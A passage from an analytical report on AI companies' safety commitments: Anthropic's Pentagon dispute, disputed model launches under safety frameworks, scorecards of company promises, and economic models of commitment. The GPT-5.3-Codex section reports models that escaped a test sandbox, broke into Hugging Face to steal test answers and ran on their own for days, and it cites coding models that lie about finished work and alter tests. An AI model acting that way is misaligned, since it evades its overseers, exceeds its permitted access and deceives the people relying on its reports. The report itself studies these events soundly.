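On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case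 because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

### What the refusal cost

A published limit doesn't lose a company any sales until a customer wants to buy what it forbids, so until then readers can't tell whether the company means it. OpenAI's military ban was still untested in this way in 2023. Anthropic's two limits had been in its military policy all along, but they became good evidence of its commitment only when a customer demanded their removal, named a penalty and set a deadline, and Anthropic refused.

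The financial harm to Anthropic is harder to measure than the threat it faced. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about the designation. But Lin's injunction prevented much of this damage, and Anthropic also benefited from refusing. Claude's app overtook ChatGPT to reach first place in the App Store, according to The Decoder. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges cited evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from refusing. They called the harm "relatively contained", but accepted that Anthropic had documented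 some potentially significant losses.

Most of those gains came after the decision. Anthropic may have guessed that the public would take its side, but on 26 February the penalty was much more certain than public support. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic valued the two limits more than its Pentagon business and would accept some risk to the rest of the company. It doesn't show that Anthropic would keep the limits if doing so actually meant losing billions.

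The two courts also disagree about why the government punished Anthropic. On the D.C. Circuit's account, it penalised the refusal itself. On Lin's, the extra punishment was for arguing in public, and Anthropic might have lost only the contract if it had kept its limits quietly. The D.C. Circuit's account is the relevant one for judging Anthropic's motives, because Hegseth's ultimatum tied the threat to the contract term, and the company believed it had to accept the term or be punished.

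The refusal shows less about the rest of Anthropic's usage policy, since the company was willing to drop most of the other restrictions. It also did not ensure that the military would respect the two that remained. Lin found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. OpenAI fairly criticised laboratories that rely mainly on usage policies in national security work. If OpenAI's safety systems work as it describes, they might catch forbidden uses that Anthropic would never learn of.

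### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The D.C. Circuit's majority argued more calmly, on constitutional grounds, that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*) argues that commanders can't be sure a tool will be available when they need it if its supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

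Two episodes support that concern. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use. Still, officers planning a raid could reasonably be unwilling to depend on that answer.

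The democratic argument, that elected officials should set these limits, is also stronger than critics of the Pentagon sometimes admit. Amodei was not elected, and a company can quickly remove a limit it set for itself, as OpenAI and Google did. Anyone who wants a lasting ban on mass surveillance therefore has good reason to want it in law.

But Amodei said publicly that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and if Anthropic declines to sell its product for a particular purpose, the government is free to buy another. The argument also assumes that elected representatives have set the limits that "lawful" refers to. Congress has set few limits on bulk purchases of personal data, and the Pentagon writes its own directive on autonomous weapons. In those areas, "all lawful uses" comes close to letting the customer set its own limits.

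The argument therefore justifies the Pentagon in taking its business elsewhere, which both Anthropic and Lin accepted. It does much less to justify punishing a supplier that openly says no, partly because other suppliers will see the punishment and keep quiet about their own doubts. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic easily and had agreements with at least seven other companies within about two months. The public can't read those contracts, so it can't tell whether any of these companies may refuse the two uses that Anthropic ruled out.

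## Model releases that tested a company's own rules

Safety frameworks, unlike the Pentagon's contracts, are public, so anyone can compare a launch with the rules in force that day. Critics did this for four launches between the spring of 2025 and February 2026, and each time they concluded that the company had not followed its own framework. OpenAI argued that its rule required less than it seemed to. xAI and Google each treated a product as not covered by a rule. In the earliest case, Google released a model before publishing its safety report.

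### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the launch as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework. The label covers models that remove the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

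OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex deserved a High rating, so it treated the model as High without being certain. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, and it completed 80% of the attack scenarios in a simulated network, against 53% for its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praises this caution but accuses OpenAI of then ignoring what the rating required.

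OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table of the risks at each level and the safeguards they require. A model rated High in cybersecurity requires strong security, protection against malicious users, and, if OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment." Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model skilled at hacking might be able to disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it.

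To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and ran an automated monitor over conversations. Testers spent more than 3,500 hours trying to defeat the monitor. OpenAI did not claim to have met the misalignment requirement. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the requirement's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

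| Question | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When does a High rating in cybersecurity require misalignment safeguards? | When OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally | Only when the model also has long-range autonomy |
| How can OpenAI show that a model lacks autonomy? | With evaluations of long-range autonomy | With proxies, because it has no robust evaluation |
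| How closely should OpenAI watch the model? | Oversight that "detects and prevents" harm is one of several acceptable safeguards | It reviews internal use after the fact, which it calls inadequate for a formal safeguards report |

The framework contains the words "in conjunction with", which OpenAI quotes in its note, but they are in the column about risk. That column describes a surge in ordinary cyberattacks and a model that escapes OpenAI's controls, and it mentions autonomy only in the second case. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a safeguard exists to deal with the risk listed beside it. If that risk arises only in autonomous models, perhaps only they need the safeguard.

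Another table in the framework makes this reading harder to accept. It lists long-range autonomy separately and requires a misalignment safeguards report for any model that has this capability and is also High in any category. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would add almost nothing. On the critics' reading, the general rule covers autonomous models that are High in any category, and the cybersecurity entry covers models skilled at hacking whether or not they are autonomous. This favors the critics but isn't conclusive, because companies don't draft frameworks as carefully as legislators draft statutes.

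The framework's appendix also lists lack of autonomy as one way a model can satisfy the misalignment requirement. OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex met the rule because the model could not act alone for long. But OpenAI would have needed evaluations to prove this, and it admitted that it had only proxies, such as the programming benchmark TerminalBench. Mowshowitz reports that the new model scored 77.3% on that benchmark's second version, up from 64% for its predecessor.

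Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI broke the rule even under the company's own reading of it, because it could not rule out long-range autonomy. OpenAI assumed the worst when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but assumed the model lacked autonomy when it was unsure about that. The system card has evidence for and against autonomy. A US government testing centre found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis, but the security firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework, had confirmed the judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

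Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in April 2025, had read the rule much as the critics later did, but with the qualifier "probably". The critics' reading was therefore the natural one, though there was some doubt about the text before OpenAI had any reason to exploit it.

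The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI could have settled the doubt by amending the framework before the launch. Instead, OpenAI announced the narrower meaning in the document released with the model, when California's SB 53 already required it to follow its published framework. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had always understood the rule that way, which would make the note a late clarification, or noticed the ambiguity only after the model crossed the threshold, in which case the launch probably influenced its reading. They also can't see the results the Safety Advisory Group relied on.

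### The same safeguard in July

Five months later, OpenAI revealed that the newly launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken out of a locked-down test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The models reportedly operated on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

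This made the risk that the disputed safeguard was meant to address much less hypothetical, and OpenAI could no longer use the defence it had given in February. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, since different models were involved. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

Critics also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the higher danger level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading suggested that the models had reached it, but he acknowledged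 that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the models may not have found the most serious kinds of flaw. The second criterion does not mention severity, though OpenAI could still dispute whether the attack was new or the target well defended.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. OpenAI has since described monitoring of all agentic uses of its Astra model, including during training and evaluation, with alerts that lead to a review and can interrupt risky activity. This is much closer to the oversight described in the framework than February's after-the-fact checks were.

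### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires the company to reassess a model's risks when a new version shows "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Subscribers to its most expensive plan got the upgrade immediately, and selected researchers and companies could apply to use it in their own software.

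Google's launch post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, calls this "a major upgrade" and reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gallagher contrasts that with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Pro is the ordinary model. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) reports that the previous version of Deep Think scored 45.1% in December, so the score rose by about 40 points rather than 53. Progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, was much smaller, from 41.0% to 48.4%. Even so, Google could hardly call the upgrade major and also deny a material increase in performance.

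Neither the launch post nor Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports any safety tests. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the company said additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. If those evaluations amounted to a new risk assessment, Google followed the rule, because the sentence requires an assessment but doesn't mention publishing one.

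The first reply was that the upgrade fell outside the rule. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives this some support, describing Deep Think as "an optional setting" of that model. But Google had published a separate card for the previous generation of Deep Think, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, so it had not always treated the mode as just a setting.

A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Gallagher concludes that Deep Think was probably running on an entirely new model, which people used for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so "entirely new" may be too strong. But the card also says that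 3.1 Pro "significantly outperforms" the older model, which is enough to meet the rule's condition.

Google sets an alert threshold some way below each dangerous level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next scheduled test will reach the dangerous level. This buffer lets Google rely on earlier tests instead of repeating every test for every small update. But Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold in cybersecurity, so Google could not rely on the buffer there and needed new tests.

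The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports such tests and a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The model had not reached any of the dangerous levels. It did better than Gemini 3 Pro on hacking and AI research tasks, and it almost always solved three tests of situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances) that no other model had solved consistently.

The card is dated February 2026 but does not give the test dates, and the public record doesn't show whether Google ran the tests before or after the 12th. If it ran them before, it had reassuring results when the Midas Project asked and did not share them for another week. If it ran them after, subscribers were using the upgrade before the full assessment was complete.

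Two months later, Google changed the rule. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, requires another assessment of a new version only if its abilities have increased materially and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The old text gave the second point as the reason for reassessing models, while the new text makes it a condition. Google could now accept that an upgrade like Deep Think's was a large improvement and still decide that it didn't need a new assessment. There is no evidence that the dispute prompted the revision, which also tightened the framework by adding lower danger levels for some risks.

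### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's rule needed much less interpretation because it contained a number. The company published its first complete framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline under the Seoul commitments. Gallagher reports that it barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when put under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had scored 71.9%.

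xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A programming tool does have fewer occasions than a chatbot to mislead people in conversation. But programmers depend on what it tells them about its own work, and one developer quoted by Mowshowitz complained that coding models still "lie about finishing work" and alter tests to make them pass. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. The exemption therefore removed the limit from a kind of model for which honesty matters a good deal.

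xAI's next disputed score was closer to the line. Grok 4.1 Thinking, released later, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but also places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if the figure measures lying. If it did measure honesty, the model might have lied in as many as 51% of cases and failed. On the likelier interpretation, xAI kept its promise with a model that lied in almost half of the test cases, so the limit was lenient as well as narrowly applied.

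The 50% limit made the discrepancy with Grok Code Fast 1 easy to spot, but the figures don't show how xAI decided on the exemption. If xAI decided to exclude coding models before it saw the score of 71.9%, it only worded the framework badly. If it decided afterwards, the limit had no effect on the first model that exceeded it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model that scored 49% is more honest in general or was trained to do better on that benchmark.

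### Gemini 2.5 Pro and late reports

In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish what their systems could and couldn't do. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published the report, and Fortune described this as an apparent breach of Google's promises to the US government and at international summits.

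Of the four complaints, this one involves the least dispute about the rule's meaning. Google did not claim that the model was exempt. A company that publishes late can still say it kept a promise to publish, but the report loses much of its value because people have already decided whether to use the model and outside experts can no longer object before the launch. The delay also lets the company adjust how it describes its tests to suit the public's reaction to the model, although it may just reflect slow editing and legal review.

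Until the card appeared, the only evidence that Google had tested the model in advance was its own statement. In it, Google did not give the results or say whether a bad one could have stopped the release.

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, weeks before publishing its system card, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail, according to Fortune. Google has since done better with its main models, though not with the upgraded Deep Think. It published the card for Gemini 3 Pro the same month as the model and the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside the model.

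### Specific rules are easier to break

The critics relied partly on what the companies themselves disclosed. OpenAI said publicly that its monitoring fell short of what a safeguards report would need, and the Midas Project's case would have been much weaker without that admission.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI is accused of breaking the law because it made good commitments and was honest about not meeting them. A company that promised only "appropriate" safeguards would be almost impossible to catch in a violation. Gallagher similarly says that Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

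Competition probably played some part in the three launches of 2025 and 2026 that tested a framework, though none of the companies has said that a rival affected how it read its rules. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, and Google's upgrade followed a week later. It isn't known how long OpenAI would have needed to build monitoring that could stop a model in time, or how long a full assessment of Deep Think would have delayed Google. Changing a framework's text is quicker than either, and Google has already added a condition to its rule. OpenAI said in February that future versions of its framework would state the narrower meaning explicitly.

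## Scoring companies against their promises

The four disputed launches became known because somebody objected to them, so they can't show how companies usually treat their promises. Several groups of researchers have therefore applied the same test to many companies.

### Thirty questions about the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the White House pledges, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so a company's score depended on what it had chosen to publish.

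One indicator comes from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Adobe got a zero because it had described an AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence that the team had any power. Anthropic also got a zero because it had called safety work a key company goal but said nothing similar about its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection passed, on evidence that they had built safety assessments into their launch process and let staff use a full range of tools against malicious users.

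Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. Anthropic met 24 of the 30, or 80%, and OpenAI met 25, or 83%. One convincing paragraph about the authority of Anthropic's trust and safety team would have tied the two companies, even if nothing about the team had changed.

The average score was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on the pledge to protect model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17% for this pledge, while its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from the data company Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in a table.

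Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and gave the same mark in 363 of them, or about 76%. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The team settled the other 117 by discussion, and blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the pledges. With that many debatable marks, OpenAI's lead of one over Anthropic means very little, but scoring disagreements are unlikely to explain its lead of 21 over Apple.

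### What a zero and a one can mean

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so. Only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, committed the companies to publishing anything. A company may guard its model weights well and say little about how, because the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company had published enough to pass each of the three indicators on model weights. Some signatories develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect.

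A score of one is also weaker evidence than it looks. Eight companies automatically got all four marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. One of them was Anthropic, whose score would be 20 out of 26, or 77%, without those indicators. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps.

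The scores also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. For example, all 16 companies published what their models could do, but they would presumably have done so without promising the White House, because it helps sell the models.

Yes-or-no marks also don't show when a company weakens a promise. Anthropic earned its mark for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. In May 2025 the company narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 safeguards had to stop, but that change alone would not have lost it the mark.

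### How much the frameworks promise

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, assessed how much the companies' safety frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

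A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, so the low marks don't come only from asking for the impossible, though nuclear power may be an unfair standard for an industry this young. Much of the problem is vague wording. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its commitment.

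Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without clear justification. They argue that outsiders need a log of changes, with reasons, to tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. A log helps only if it is complete, but in October 2024 Anthropic's log left out its wider exception for careless rivals.

The study scores what companies wrote, and mostly whether a commitment is there at all. Cohere's 8% therefore shows that it has promised very little that anybody could check, not that it is careless.

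### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, mainly AI. For this latest edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 under 37 indicators, including benchmark results, outside testing, whistleblower protection and policy lobbying. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, and the institute averaged them. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators in a domain, and not all of them graded every domain.

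Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anyone can check this finding without relying on the experts' grades by comparing the old and new wording, as the earlier examples from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show. The change is worse in Meta's case because its first framework had been fairly firm about halting.

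The grades for safety frameworks, however, hardly reflect the retreat. Anthropic's rose from a C in the summer of 2025 to a C+ that winter and a B- in 2026, after it had given up its promise to pause alone. Between the last two editions, Meta's grade also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same and only Google DeepMind's fell. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the reviewers also credited Anthropic with detailed thresholds, a responsible officer and outside reviews of its Risk Reports, some of which were added in the same rewrite that ended the promise. A framework's overall grade can therefore rise even when the company removes its most important commitment.

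### Have the scores changed?

The Future of Life Institute published two editions in 2025. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) covered seven companies with 34 indicators, and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) covered eight with 35. These are the overall scores from all three editions, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
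|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | 0.33 |

The seven companies graded in all three editions averaged 1.40, then 1.64, then 1.47, with no clear trend. OpenAI's official grade fell from C+ to C in 2026, but its score dropped by only 0.03, and the text of the 2026 edition still lists the grade as C+ in one place. A change in the panel could easily move a score that much. Two reviewers left after the winter edition and one joined. If one reviewer out of seven grades a company a letter lower than a predecessor did, the average drops by about 0.14. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so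 outsiders can't correct for this effect.

The institute kept all 35 of the winter indicators in 2026 and added two, on safety incidents and military use, so those two editions are fairly comparable. Still, DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then halved within a year, and its safety practices seem unlikely to have improved and then worsened that much.

Some score changes probably reflect how much the companies cooperated. Answering the institute's survey is itself one of the indicators. Meta skipped the survey for the previous edition but answered it for the 2026 edition, and its score rose. xAI stopped answering and its score fell, though its grades also dropped in domains where the survey matters less.

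Another scorecard has the same difficulty. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. But in 2025 the researchers raised the standard for several indicators, added new companies that scored badly, and got reports from only 30% of the companies they approached, down from 74%. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Some of the fall probably reflects a real drop in disclosure, but nobody can say how much.

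Checking specific promises across editions works better than comparing averages. In the winter of 2025, for example, the institute recorded that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblower policy soon. Anthropic had published it by the following summer, but no headline reported that it had kept the promise.

### The institute's aims and Mistral's objection

The institute says it wants the index to put pressure on companies. It has campaigned for AI regulation and for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

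One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects on the page containing Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. A company can reasonably reject the statement and still keep every promise it has made. The indicator is one of ten in one of six domains, so if the weights are equal, it could change a company's overall score by about 0.07. That is too little to decide most of the rankings, but it is more than twice the drop in OpenAI's score between the last two editions.

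Strict reviewers would probably lower every grade without changing the order much. A reader who thinks the institute exaggerates the dangers can therefore discount the C+ and still take the gap between Anthropic and xAI seriously.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It told Axios that with such models "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed", so customers can add the controls they need. This is a fair complaint about some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. That is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights.

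Releasing weights doesn't explain the rest of Mistral's result, because a company that releases them can still write a safety framework. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, yet the institute found no such framework. On Stanford's index, developers of open models score better on average than the others, but Mistral's score fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, though it prepared its own report in 2024 and not in 2025.

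### Better behaved or better documented

Companies that publish a lot do well on these scorecards, but they also account for most of the known broken or weakened promises. Anthropic came first in the rankings by Stelling and colleagues and by the institute, and second in the one by Wang and colleagues. It also has the longest record of rewritten safety promises. The disputed launches showed that a broken promise is easiest to catch when the promise is specific.

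Anthropic's two first places do not independently confirm each other. The institute's own reviewers graded the safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied.

The White House scores come closest to measuring conduct separately from the number of promises, because all 16 companies made nearly the same promises. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories' business practices already fitted the pledges better. But large developers also write more model cards and policy documents, which could explain their higher scores, and counting only documents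 can't separate the two explanations.

Rankings also depend on what is being scored. OpenAI came first in the White House study, but by 2025 it was last among the six companies that Stanford had scored every year. This was partly because Stanford asks for basic facts such as a model's size and design, and OpenAI earned no marks for those.

Suppose one company makes 40 checkable promises and breaks four, while another makes five and breaks one. The first would be in the news four times as often, although it breaks a tenth of its promises and the second breaks a fifth. To calculate those rates, researchers would need a list of every promise and what became of it. None of these scorecards provides one, because a low mark can mean that a company broke a promise, never made it, or never documented it.

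Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, on what they did about each part of it. They cite Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments as an example for other companies because it lists each commitment beside the actions Anthropic says it took, so outsiders at least know which claims to check.

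## What a quiet change can prove: models and inference

Without a list of every promise and what became of it, people judge an AI company from the few changes they know about. How much a change proves about a company depends on how likely a different kind of company would have been to make the same change in the same position. Economists' models of promises and races help with that comparison. In these models, a company can write a vague promise, or drop a clear one, without having lied.

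### Vague promises and promises that lapse

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different decisions, the sender will report only a range that contains the fact.

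Suppose the danger of a new model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. Lawmakers want restrictions to match the danger. The company wants them 0.1 lower, and it dislikes a miss in either direction equally. If lawmakers believed exact figures, the company would understate the danger by 0.1, so they can't rely on exact figures. They can rely on a cruder report, such as whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If the company says "below", they set restrictions at 0.35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", they set them at 0.85. A company whose model is exactly at 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, and any other company does better by answering honestly. When interests differ by 0.1, a report can distinguish at most two ranges. When they differ by 0.25 or more, lawmakers can't learn anything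 from what the company says.

According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a sender can reveal everything when its interests are identical to the receiver's, but its messages are worthless when their interests are directly opposed. Partly conflicting interests would therefore produce vague wording in a safety framework even if it was drafted carefully. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to facts that a sender can withhold but not falsify. Safety frameworks fall somewhere between, because a company that misstates its practices risks embarrassment and, in California, legal action.

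A promise can fail even when both sides understand it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why with the example of a flood plain. A government doesn't want houses there, so it says it won't build levees to protect them. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best thing the government can do. People foresee this and build houses, and the government then builds the levees. The same problem arises with patents. Once a product has been invented, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expect that policy, few will invent. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it can occur without short-sightedness or bad faith.

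A promise to pause can work in the same way. Suppose a company gains 15 in trust from recruits and lawmakers by making the promise, and would later lose 10 by pausing. Making the promise and keeping it leaves the company 5 better off. But by the time the dangerous model is ready, the company already has the 15, and pausing would only lose it 10. If outsiders foresee this, they never give the trust, and the company ends up with nothing. Even a company that cared only about profit would therefore gain from making a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because breaking it would hurt the company or be impossible. Safety frameworks that their own authors can revise are a poor way to make one. A company may drop such a promise even if its values haven't changed since it made it.

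In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted something close to this for AI companies, writing in a passage Gallagher quotes that safety policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and suppliers of computing power who pay for training runs costing billions won't tolerate promises that hold back returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety has to act like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier. OpenAI added its competitor clause nine months after the prediction, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone after nineteen months.

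A prediction deserves more credit than an explanation supplied afterwards. This one is hard to refute, though, because if a policy survives, somebody can always say that it isn't inconvenient yet. Anthropic's investors did not object when it delayed training in November 2026, at least on the first morning. Hermle and Leicht's argument also explains why companies would retreat but not why they would do so quietly, and Anthropic made its largest retreat openly.

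### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

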